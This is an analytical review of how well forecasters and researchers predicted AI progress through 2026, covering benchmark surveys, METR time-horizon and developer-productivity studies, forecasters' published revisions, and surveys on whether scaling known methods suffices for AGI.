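Other groups predicted later dates. In AI Impacts' December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 researchers, Todd reports, the median date for AI to solve such a problem was about 2054. On Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024), 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035. That question is stricter than LEAP's, since the AI must work alone and a peer-reviewed journal must publish the proof. Todd had given a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2027.

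LEAP's rules may give good scores to people who assigned a low probability to an event that happened in 2026. The question resolves as "yes" only if the Clay Mathematics Institute reports that someone has found a solution. If humans and AI worked together, most of a panel of five mathematicians must also agree that the AI's contribution was original and important, and that the solution would probably have been impossible without it. The institute's rules require two years to pass after publication before it awards a prize. If it reports no solution before then, the version of the question that ends in December 2027 will resolve as "no".

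### The AI Digest survey

The group that best predicted benchmark scores had unusually high expectations of AI. Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked 421 people, recruited mainly through X and its newsletter, to predict the state of AI at the end of 2025. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction. Epoch AI published the following results. The starting values include o3, a model OpenAI announced while the survey was open.

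| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; 1 = human experts) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contest tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn |
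| Americans naming technology as the country's most important problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

Epoch AI concludes that the forecasters were mostly right about benchmarks. That seems fair on average, but accuracy varied. Two forecasts were almost exactly right, one was seven points too high, and two were too low by 13 and 20 points. Some forecasters who explained their Cybench forecast expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that is good at hacking would attract scrutiny.

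The biggest miss was revenue, which was nearly twice the forecast. Part of the reason is that the survey's starting figure used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The three companies' combined figure at the end of that year was closer to $6.4 billion. Many participants expected revenue to double or triple, which would give at most $19.2 billion from the corrected figure, but it grew about 4.8-fold. Forecasters underestimated revenue again the following year. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion of annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but Todd notes that they passed $100 billion by July.

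However, participants overestimated how much public concern would grow. They expected the share of Americans naming technology as the most important problem to more than quadruple, but it rose only slightly.

A successor survey closed on 25 January 2026. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, it covers benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. Its questions run to the end of the year, so there are no scores yet.

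*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, forecast faster progress than the survey did, and actual progress has mostly been slower than it forecast. In the scenario, AI takes over coding and then reaches superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own project's forecasts in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, a year of the scenario takes about 18 months. A preliminary update in July 2026 raised the figure to about 75%.

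Lifland and Kokotajlo's main grades for the scenario range from 58% to 66%, but averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%. The scenario, which many people considered extreme, predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, and the best actual score was 74.5%. But it slightly underestimated OpenAI's annualised revenue, which was about $20 billion rather than the predicted $18 billion.

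### Developers who expected AI to save them time

The clearest overestimate comes from a METR trial reported in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). In the trial, 16 developers did 246 real tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. They listed the tasks before a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each one, because having AI might otherwise have changed which tasks they chose.

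The developers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. Outside experts expected a larger cut, with economists predicting 39% and machine-learning specialists 38%. Instead, tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. At the end of the study, the developers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

The size of the effect is uncertain because the study had so few developers, and the confidence interval runs from 2% longer to 39% longer. Even the low end is far from what anyone had predicted. The setting was also hard for AI. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict quality standards, and the developers already knew them very well. They mostly used the Cursor code editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues stress that the result doesn't show that AI is useless in other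 settings or that later models would fail in this one.

METR began a larger study in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimates that ten developers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. New recruits took an estimated 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks they probably understate the time AI saves. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting tasks that would take him twenty hours but that AI could finish in two. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

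Later evidence points to larger gains, though it comes from weaker or narrower measures. In a survey METR (2026) published in May 2026, technical workers' median estimate was that AI made them three times as fast. METR's own staff, who knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been, reported the smallest gains in the value of their work of any group it studied. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster. Those using Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people using the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. This compares two models on one task, so it doesn't measure the gain over working without AI.

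The developers in the first trial misjudged the tools they already had, rather than how fast new ones would arrive. A 24% saving may have been about right for the tools of a year later. Faster coding also doesn't translate directly into more finished software. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) found in data from 718 firms that AI agents made programmers more productive at writing code, but part of the gain disappeared before it reached the firms' output. Colleagues took longer to review the code and sent more of it back for changes.

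### Self-driving cars

Self-driving cars have arrived much later than their promoters predicted. In 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. By the last quarter of 2024, autonomous vehicles provided only 0.27% of ride-hailing trips in the United States, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (LEAP). Waymo now carries paying passengers without a driver in several American cities, and one LEAP expert said in 2025 that it was more than doubling in size every year.

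In LEAP, the median expert forecasts that the share of trips will reach 20% by 2030, compared with 12% for the public and 8% for superforecasters. Doubling every year from 0.27% would bring the share to about 17% by late 2030, so the experts expect slightly faster growth than that. Their combined forecast for 2027 is about 7%, which would require the share to triple every year. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, the superforecaster argues that 7% is too high because companies have to expand city by city and deal with new regulations each time. He thinks AI's capabilities build up faster than they are put to use.

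### Checkable tasks and the choice of questions

Most of the large underestimates concern tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as competition mathematics, programming problems and cybersecurity challenges. This is consistent with training with automatic checking having improved models faster than forecasters expected. The overestimates about developers, public concern and self-driving cars all concern outcomes that depend on how people and institutions respond to AI.

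The pattern has important exceptions. A computer can mark SWE-bench Verified, but the AI Digest participants and *AI 2027* both predicted faster progress on it than occurred. Revenue depends on millions of customers, yet forecasters underestimated it more than any of the five benchmarks in the AI Digest survey. AI use at work also grew faster than expected. Todd reports that most LEAP forecasters predicted AI would assist with 4% of work by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%.

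The pattern is also hard to test because organisers prefer questions with indisputable answers. They can look up a benchmark score or a company's revenue, but judging how well AI manages a legal case or runs a research programme would take a lot of effort. Few people have made forecasts about such tasks that can be scored, so forecasters might have overestimated progress there without the record showing it.

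Tallying forecasts before their deadlines also overcounts unexpectedly fast progress. If a forecaster gives AI a 60% chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2040, a solution in 2026 can be counted as early right away, but disappointing progress can't be counted until 2040. AI has already reached LEAP's 2030 forecasts for FrontierMath and LiveCodeBench Pro, so this bias affects them. The AI Digest survey avoids it because all its questions ended on the same date.

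The starting score also affects how far a forecast can miss in each direction. If the best model has already solved one of 15 problems, a forecast of two can be at most one problem too high but as many as 13 too low.

Collections of famous predictions show the opposite result. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records what it calls the loudest public predictions about AI. Of the five it had settled by September 2026, only the prediction of an IMO gold medal had come true. The failures included Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. Bold claims attract attention because they go beyond what most people expect, so a list of them will contain many overestimates even when the typical forecast is too low.

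The benchmark questions in the 2022 tournament avoid most of these problems. The institute chose them before anyone knew how well language models would do, put them to people with a range of opinions, and asked for forecasts of the scores on set dates. AI progress on these questions was clearly faster than both the experts and the superforecasters expected. General caution is unlikely to explain this, because the participants greatly overestimated progress in climate technology.

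## Forecasters and researchers on why they were surprised

Scores show that many forecasts of AI progress were too low, but not why. Some forecasters have publicly described specific errors they made. These accounts don't show how common the errors were, because people who weren't surprised have less reason to write about it. When LEAP questioned its whole panel twice, most members hardly changed their forecast of AI's importance.

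### Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026

Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, published predictions for 2026 on 14 January. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), she wrote that her forecasts for software engineering already looked much too conservative.

In January, the longest 50% time horizon METR had measured was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. If the horizon doubles every *d* days, five hours grows to 5 × 2^(365/*d*) hours in a year. That forecast depends heavily on which years a forecaster uses to estimate the doubling time.

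| Years used | Doubling time | Horizon a year later, starting from 5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 212 days | 16 hours |
| 2024–2025 | 118 days | 43 hours |
| 2025 only | 3.5 months | 54 hours |

Cotra's median forecast for the time horizon at the end of 2026 was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40 hours. She started from a rule of thumb that horizons double twice a year, which gives 20 hours, and added a little in case progress had sped up. Her median implies a doubling time of about 160 days. She took the 118-day doubling time seriously but never calculated the horizon it implied, which was above her 80th percentile. She concludes that she should have extrapolated from the previous year rather than the previous seven years.

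She already had the data, but she relied on an outdated summary of it. The drawback of her remedy is that few new models come out in a single year, so a forecaster may mistake a brief spurt for a trend.

In February METR measured Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, at about 12 hours. (METR first reported 14.5 hours, then corrected an error in its analysis.) Reaching Cotra's 24 hours by December would take one doubling in ten months, slower than even the seven-year trend.

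However, the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. Over two and a half months, the three doubling times in the table would raise a five-hour horizon to between 6.4 and 8.2 hours. All of those values are inside the interval, so the measurement couldn't show which trend was right. Cotra gave more weight to the results on individual tasks. METR estimated that 19 of its tasks would take a person more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once in six attempts, and four of them every time.

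The interval was so wide because METR was running out of tasks that the best models fail, a problem known as saturation. When METR (2026) released this set in January, it acknowledged that few of the tasks were too hard for the latest models. A time horizon has no upper limit, so its uncertainty grows as the hard tasks run out, whereas a score close to 100% on an ordinary benchmark looks precise. People had also completed only five of the 19 longest tasks under timed conditions, and METR had estimated how long the rest would take.

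Cotra's new guess was that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year, partly because she thought long projects were easier to divide than short ones. Several people can't share the fixing of one small bug, but they can usually work on different parts of a month-long project at once. If agents could reliably complete 80-hour tasks, some might manage others and keep a project of any size moving. She doubts that this would work completely, because dividing a six-month project so cleanly might itself take two months.

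In November METR published results from a new set with much longer tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, AI had reached Cotra's 80th percentile for the end of the year by early September, when OpenAI released the model. Counting from the release of Opus 4.5, the doubling times in the table would have given about 13, 26 and 32 hours by then. The result is closest to the forecast based on 2025 alone, which supports her diagnosis, although the change of tasks makes the comparison rough. Her revised guess may be too high, because at 3.6 months per doubling, 40 hours in early September becomes about 85 hours by the end of December.

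### How far to trust a time horizon

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. For each AI system, it then fits a curve relating the system's chance of success to the time people needed, and reads the time horizon off that curve. Since May 2026, METR has warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had at the time.

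These professionals are new to the code they work on, so they need more time than a regular employee would, in some cases perhaps ten times as much. A 50% success rate also doesn't mean that a second attempt is likely to fix a failure. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always completed about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, and never completed another third.

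The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single measurement. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. This matters for Cotra's case because her mistake concerned the doubling time.

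However, the same proportional increase in task length is harder to achieve at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. A doubling time of 3.5 months is roughly a tenfold increase in a year, so AI made approximately the second, harder jump in 2025.

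METR's tasks are also cleaner than most real work, since a computer can score them. The November update added some tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, said he was not surprised.

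*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons projected from benchmark scores with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. At an 80% success rate, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's work and 41 times as long as those in Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, so if both horizons grew at METR's current rate, the horizon in OpenAI's work would be about 18 months behind the projected one. Naam argues that the gap is growing. If so, progress on messier work may have been less surprising than progress on METR's tasks, which Cotra underestimated.

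### Andrej Karpathy and the coding agents

In October 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called AI agents "slop" and said it would take another decade to make them work. Two months later, after trying new coding agents, he said he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes the reversal in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a review he recorded on 3 July 2026. Karpathy's second remark was about programming, so he may still expect agents for other kinds of work to take years.

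Wiblin attributes the change mainly to Opus 4.5, which tens of thousands of programmers tried that December. He was surprised too. Many in the industry had thought agents couldn't do substantial jobs until they became a hundred times more reliable, acquired continual learning or had some other major design change. As far as Wiblin could tell, continual learning hadn't progressed. More training had simply made mistakes at each step rarer.

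Opinions could change so abruptly because a small gain in reliability at each step can greatly increase the share of long projects an agent completes. Suppose a project takes 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete about 37% of such projects, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time will complete about 90%. A programmer who tried the first agent might reasonably dismiss it and then start handing work to the second. Real agents can notice and fix some of their mistakes, so these figures are only illustrative.

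The episode is also evidence about whether AGI needs new ideas. Agents turned out not to need continual learning to complete well-specified software projects, but they may still need it for jobs in which an employee has to learn for months.

### A conjecture that most mathematicians believed

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased general-purpose language model had disproved a famous conjecture about the unit distance problem, the question of how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model used no mathematical software.

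Wiblin reports that mathematicians were impressed and gave three reasons why nobody had found the disproof. Most of them believed the conjecture, so few were trying to refute it. The disproof relied on a technique from a very different branch of mathematics, which few people working on the problem would have known. It was also long and tedious. One mathematician had started on the same approach but gave up because it was becoming too complicated and might not have worked.

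These explanations suggest why people misjudge which problems will be hard for AI. A problem can stay open for decades because it needs a deep insight, or because nobody with the right combination of knowledge has had the patience to finish it. A model trained on the literature of every branch of mathematics can explore many dead ends with little effort, so the second kind may be much easier for AI. The researchers who told AI Impacts that long-standing problems would be solved only after HLMI may have assumed that older problems need more insight.

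This result didn't lead Wiblin to bring his AGI forecast forward. In July he was slightly surprised that AI hadn't achieved more in mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and noted that the renaissance he once expected had not arrived. OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem two months later.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario

Daniel Kokotajlo, the founder of the AI Futures Project, anticipated more of AI's recent progress than most people did. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story of AI's development. In *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Collier (2026) went through the story with him and found it "frighteningly accurate".

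Kokotajlo predicted that models would write "notes to self" before answering, and that developers would organise them into "bureaucracies" in which some models call on others and check their work. Developers now use both techniques and call them chain of thought and agent scaffolds. He also predicted training runs that cost more than $100 million, useful AI assistants in 2026, and American restrictions on chip exports to China, which came two years earlier than he predicted.

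He made his forecasts by asking what the obvious next step would be with existing technology. Once a model can predict text well, developers can train it to hold a conversation, then to reason at length, then to use tools. He thinks he was lucky to get the years right.

He expected developers to train agents on games such as Diplomacy, but they used problems in mathematics, coding and web research. He now thinks he should have considered the costs, because processing video games is very expensive and would bring in little extra revenue. He also expected the chip shortage to ease in 2024, and AI propaganda to become so pervasive that political groups would build separate technologies. But he underestimated chatbot use. He predicted hundreds of millions of regular users by 2026, and says there are already billions.

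The technical steps Kokotajlo foresaw were mostly extensions or combinations of methods that existed in 2021. This is some evidence that such steps can take a field a long way, though it doesn't show that they can lead to AGI. His later scenario, *AI 2027*, also includes completely new architectures and systems that learn continuously, and he expects those steps to be harder to predict.

His success is also weak evidence about forecasters in general, because other people wrote detailed scenarios in 2021 and a magazine is much less likely to interview somebody whose scenario failed.

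### The AI Futures Project's revisions

Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since revised their forecasts in both directions. In a note added to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) that November, they said that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI when they published the scenario, but that their median dates were somewhat later. By about the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" was late 2029. This is an AI so good at programming that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it. In the scenario, AI reaches this level around the start of 2027, so his forecast appears to have slipped by almost three years, though part of that gap is the difference between a most likely year and a median.

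If progress continued at the slower pace that Lifland and Kokotajlo measured for 2025, AI would advance from automated coding to superintelligence between late 2027 and mid-2029.

By April 2026 the forecasts were moving the other way, and *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) brought Kokotajlo's median forward to mid-2028. METR had released its new set of tasks and measured more models, and the forecasters now believed that time horizons were doubling faster. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the 80% time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, this lower requirement brings the forecast forward by about six months, so roughly a third of the whole revision came from a new opinion about what the goal requires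 rather than from faster measured progress.

Their next update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), changed the dates only slightly. They conceded in August that it is unclear what time horizon an automated coder would need, or whether any finite one would be enough, so they added two other measures, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up software engineers.

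The largest revision came in November, after METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to three times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) calculated that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the team's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

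They now expect AI to be able to replace a company's human researchers during 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. In August, Kokotajlo, whose forecast was the earliest in the group, gave this only a 50% chance of happening before 2029. They have several ideas about what was wrong with their model but no firm conclusion.

Other forecasters were also surprised. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calls METR's report the most important news about AI risk in the last couple of years. She explains that twice the progress requires much more than twice the research work, because progress also depends on computing power and each new improvement is harder to find. By her rough estimate, AI is making Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive.

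In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) writes that he had underestimated both how good AI already was at AI research and how fast it was improving. He changed his mind less about what would happen once AI had fully automated that research, because a shortage of computing power could still slow the research down.

All of these revisions depend on evidence that outsiders can't examine. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. If the true speed-up is near the bottom of METR's range, the AI Futures Project's August model may have been much less wrong than it looks.

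### How opinion changed between 2025 and 2026

By the summer of 2025, AI progress had sped up, but less than some forecasters had thought it might. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt writes that he had seen reasonable arguments that AI might reach a time horizon of eight hours by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of just over two hours. Greenblatt estimates that horizons had been doubling every 135 days that year, compared with 185 days in 2024 and about 210 days over the longer term.

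By October many people who follow AI expected AGI later than they had at the start of the year. Wiblin prepared a video to explain why, but opinion had reversed by the time he published it in January. In his July review he reports that he expects AGI about a year sooner than he did at the start of 2026, and he thinks this shift was typical of the people he reads. He changed his mind partly because useful agents arrived early, AI companies' revenue grew, and Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research. AI's poor performance at running real businesses moved his forecast in the other direction.

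Wiblin also corrected one of his own errors. In January he had argued that more than half of the gains in 2025 might have come from letting models reason for longer, which would eventually make AI more expensive than human workers. Models were producing hundreds or thousands of times as much text as a few years earlier, but he had not accounted for how much bigger their tasks had become. An analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the cost of completing a task with AI had stayed at about 3% of what a person would cost.

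METR's trend did not surprise him. Horizons had been doubling about every four months since 2024, as he expected, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, had also risen steadily since the first reasoning models. On this view, opinion about AI swung much more than AI progress did. Someone who ignored those swings and extended the recent trend would have forecast more accurately than most people who wrote about their surprise, including Cotra in January.

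The change of mood can still be rational. As the 100-step project shows, steady improvement can make a tool useful quite suddenly, and people who write about coding agents are usually describing how useful the agents are. The measurements were also too uncertain to rule out a real acceleration. The interval for one leading model was 5.3 to 66 hours, so horizons could have grown considerably faster than the trend line for several months without METR detecting it.

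The latest figures are hard to reconcile. The reported doubling time for horizons in November 2026 was 3.6 months, almost the same as in 2025. But METR's investigation found that Anthropic's progress over the year to October, measured by the company's own version of the Epoch index, was about twice as fast as in the year before. The two results cover different models and use different scales, so both could be correct, though one could also be wrong.

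## Surveys on whether known methods are enough

No large survey of AI researchers seems to have included a direct question about whether combining and refining known techniques would be enough to produce AGI. Organisers have instead asked whether scaling would be enough, which weaknesses AI will still have in 2030, and which lines of research might contribute most. People often cite the answers as evidence that AGI needs new ideas, so the exact questions matter.

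### The AAAI survey

The best-known result comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society. Of the respondents, 76% thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that "scaling up current AI approaches" would yield AGI. The figure appeared in a March 2025 report on the future of AI research by a panel of 24 researchers.

According to AAAI (2025), 475 people took the survey, and about a fifth of them were students. Most (67%) worked mainly in academia, and 19% worked in corporate research. Just over half were in North America.

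Probably far fewer than 475 people answered the question about scaling, because respondents chose which of the report's 17 topics to answer questions about. Slightly over 55% chose reasoning, 36% chose "AI Perception vs. Reality", which covers exaggerated claims, and 31% chose embodied AI, which covers robots and other systems that act in the physical world. The detailed percentages for two other topics suggest that roughly 167 people answered the questions on AI agents and 160 answered those on ethics and safety. If between 31% and 55% of respondents chose AGI, then about 150 to 260 people answered the scaling question, and the 76% represents about 110 to 200 of them.

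People picked topics close to their own work, which is a bigger concern than the small number of respondents. For example, 79% of those who answered the questions on reasoning said the topic was relevant to their research. Those who chose AGI may have been unusually enthusiastic about it or unusually critical of it, so the bias could run in either direction, but it would have to be large to reverse the result. If 160 people answered, the sceptics would be a minority of all 475 only if fewer than 37% of the other 315 agreed with them. With 160 respondents, the margin of error from chance alone would be about seven percentage points either way.

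The survey is also old for this field. The panel worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, so respondents answered at most about six months after OpenAI released o1, and each had to decide whether o1's new kind of training counted as a "current approach". They also answered well before the coding agents of late 2025 changed many people's minds.

### What "no" to scaling leaves open

Almost all of the 76% could expect combining known methods to be enough, or almost all could think AGI needs a new idea.

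Press reports made the result sound more specific than it was. Fortune (2025) cited a remark by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that scaling up language models alone would not lead to human-level AI, and concluded from the result that most academics in the field seemed to agree. This is a reasonable inference about the respondents, since anyone who doubts that scaling all current approaches would work should also doubt that scaling one of them would. The Decoder's headline, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, goes further, because a language model might be one component of a larger system that reaches AGI, and the scaling question didn't cover that possibility.

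Other answers in the survey suggest considerable support for integration. Among those who answered the questions on reasoning, 76.9% rated combining learning with reasoning methods as very important. In the same group, 61.8% estimated that at least half of a system with human-level reasoning would have to consist of symbolic techniques, which apply logical rules to explicitly stated facts. Symbolic AI dates from the 1950s, so a system that is half symbolic and half neural network would combine two existing approaches. However, nobody has built a hybrid that reasons as well as a person in every field, and making the two halves work together might require a new idea.

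In the questions on factual accuracy, 73% of respondents also rated research on new neural-network architectures as important or very important, and 70% said the same of external fact-checking tools. If the same people answered both questions, at least 43% gave both that rating. A new architecture can be a minor variant of an existing design or as novel as the transformer once was. A researcher can also think such work is important without believing that AGI requires it.

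The chapter on reasoning lists as an open problem whether AGI-level reasoning requires breakthroughs beyond both language models and traditional symbolic methods. But its summary of the survey includes no answers to that question.

### LEAP on the weaknesses of AI in 2030

In April and May 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked its members which factors would enable or block AGI by 2040. The published highlights include the panel's predicted dates for AGI but not its answers to this question. Even detailed results might not show whether AGI needs new ideas, because a shortage of chips or electricity could also delay it past 2040.

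LEAP has published answers to a related question from August and September 2025. It asked what percentage of the panel's experts would agree, at the end of 2030, that each of seven weaknesses was a serious cognitive limitation of the best AI systems. Of the experts who answered, 63 were computer scientists. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports these predictions:

| Weakness | Median expert prediction | Middle half of predictions |
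|---|---|---|
| Metacognition (knowing what one does and doesn't know) | 55% | 30–70% |
| Embodiment | 50% | 30–75% |
| Generalisation to new situations | 50% | 25–60% |
| Hallucination | 35% | 20–60% |
| Shallow reasoning | 30% | 20–57% |
| Collaboration between AI systems | 30% | 10–40% |
| Long-term memory | 20% | 10–40% |

As with LEAP's three scenarios, these are predictions of how a panel will vote, not probabilities that each weakness will persist.

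A weakness can also be serious without needing a new idea to fix it. One roboticist on the panel described embodied AI as "severely data restricted", a problem that more data might fix. LEAP's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work, so a system could meet it and still be clumsy in the physical world.

The experts' written explanations are more informative about whether AI needs new ideas. Experts who expected few votes for the limitations tended to think more computing power, larger models and more data would help, while those who expected many often wrote that AI needs "entirely new architectures".

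Opinions also varied by weakness. Most forecasters thought the memory problem was solvable, and the optimists pointed to searchable databases and agents that keep a record of their work. Several said collaboration between AI systems mainly required integration and common standards. But few were optimistic about metacognition and continual learning, which LEAP discusses together. One forecaster did not know how to solve this with reinforcement learning and wrote that "serious fundamental advances are needed".

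The panel therefore worried least about long-term memory, even though it is the ability on which GPT-5 scored zero in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. The panel seems to have thought storing information was much easier than learning from it. LEAP does not count how many people gave each explanation, so it's unclear how common each view was.

The same survey included LEAP's question about the Millennium Prize problems. Experts who thought AI was unlikely to help solve one of them often argued that the language models of the time could not do such work, and several said it would take entirely new architectures. Most of those who thought it likely expected gradual improvements to be enough, especially if the models worked with people and with specialised tools such as proof-checking software. A year later, a large team of AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. This looks more like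 what the optimists described, although OpenAI's model could contain undisclosed new methods.

Some of the sceptics may also have been calling for something less than a breakthrough. The new architectures they mentioned included neurosymbolic systems, which combine neural networks with symbolic reasoning. Building one could count as integration rather than a breakthrough under the definitions used here.

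### Older surveys and interviews

The 2012–2013 poll on high-level machine intelligence, reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), also asked which research approaches "might contribute the most" to machines able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. Respondents could choose any number of approaches. About 550 people were invited and 170 replied.

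Almost a third (32.5%) chose methods that were "currently completely unknown". More people (42%) chose integrated cognitive architectures, which combine abilities such as memory, planning and learning in one system. Respondents could choose both, and choosing an approach doesn't imply that they thought it was necessary. Müller and Bostrom included the question mainly to get people thinking before they gave dates, and attached little importance to the particular options.

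The list included artificial neural networks (chosen by 39.6%), faster hardware (37.3%) and large datasets (35.5%), which are three main ingredients of today's language models. None won a majority, and cognitive science was more popular than all three. So most of these experts overlooked methods that already existed and would turn out to matter a lot.

Carla Zoe Cremer interviewed 25 experts in 2019 and early 2020, before OpenAI released GPT-3. They included machine-learning researchers, other computer scientists, philosophers, psychologists, neuroscientists and mathematicians. Cremer asked them what might prevent deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, from producing human-level AI. They named 40 limitations, some of them overlapping.

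Cremer chose the experts to collect a wide range of arguments, so the interviews can't show how common each view was among researchers. They do show why experts who agreed on deep learning's weaknesses disagreed about how to fix them. For example, pessimists thought its difficulty with grammar was evidence of a missing insight, while optimists thought neural networks could learn grammar or that intelligence didn't require it. Language models now write grammatically without being programmed with the rules, so the optimists were right that this weakness didn't need a separate solution.

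Some of the optimists already held something close to the integration view. They thought it plausible that researchers had found all the foundational insights and that gradual improvements to deep learning would be enough. One suggested that steps such as training networks on public collections of code could eventually lead to superintelligence. The pessimists thought that essential ideas were missing and that the necessary scaling would be infeasible or too inefficient. Cremer traced much of the disagreement to five open questions, including whether neural networks form abstract concepts and whether planning ability can emerge from training.

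A larger survey followed in May and June 2022, about six months before ChatGPT was released. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) reports the answers of 327 researchers in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. They made up about 5% of the researchers who had published at least two papers at the field's main venues in the previous three years.

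Only 17% of respondents agreed that "scaled-up implementations of established existing techniques" could solve every important practical problem in NLP, given the computing power and data that might exist this century. In one way this is a lower bar than AGI, because it covers only language. But the word "every" means that a single exception is enough reason to disagree. The question also leaves out integration, much as the AAAI question does.

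The researchers predicted, on average, that 47% of their colleagues would agree, almost three times the actual figure. This was the survey's largest gap between predicted and actual agreement. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of scaling did not reflect what most of the field thought. Their result is a good reason to distrust the impression that most people in AI now see AGI as an engineering problem, unless a survey supports it.

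In the 2022 survey, 57% also agreed that large-scale models were a significant step towards AGI. Only 17% thought scaling would solve every language problem, so around 40% or more must have thought the models were real progress but that scaling them would not be enough.

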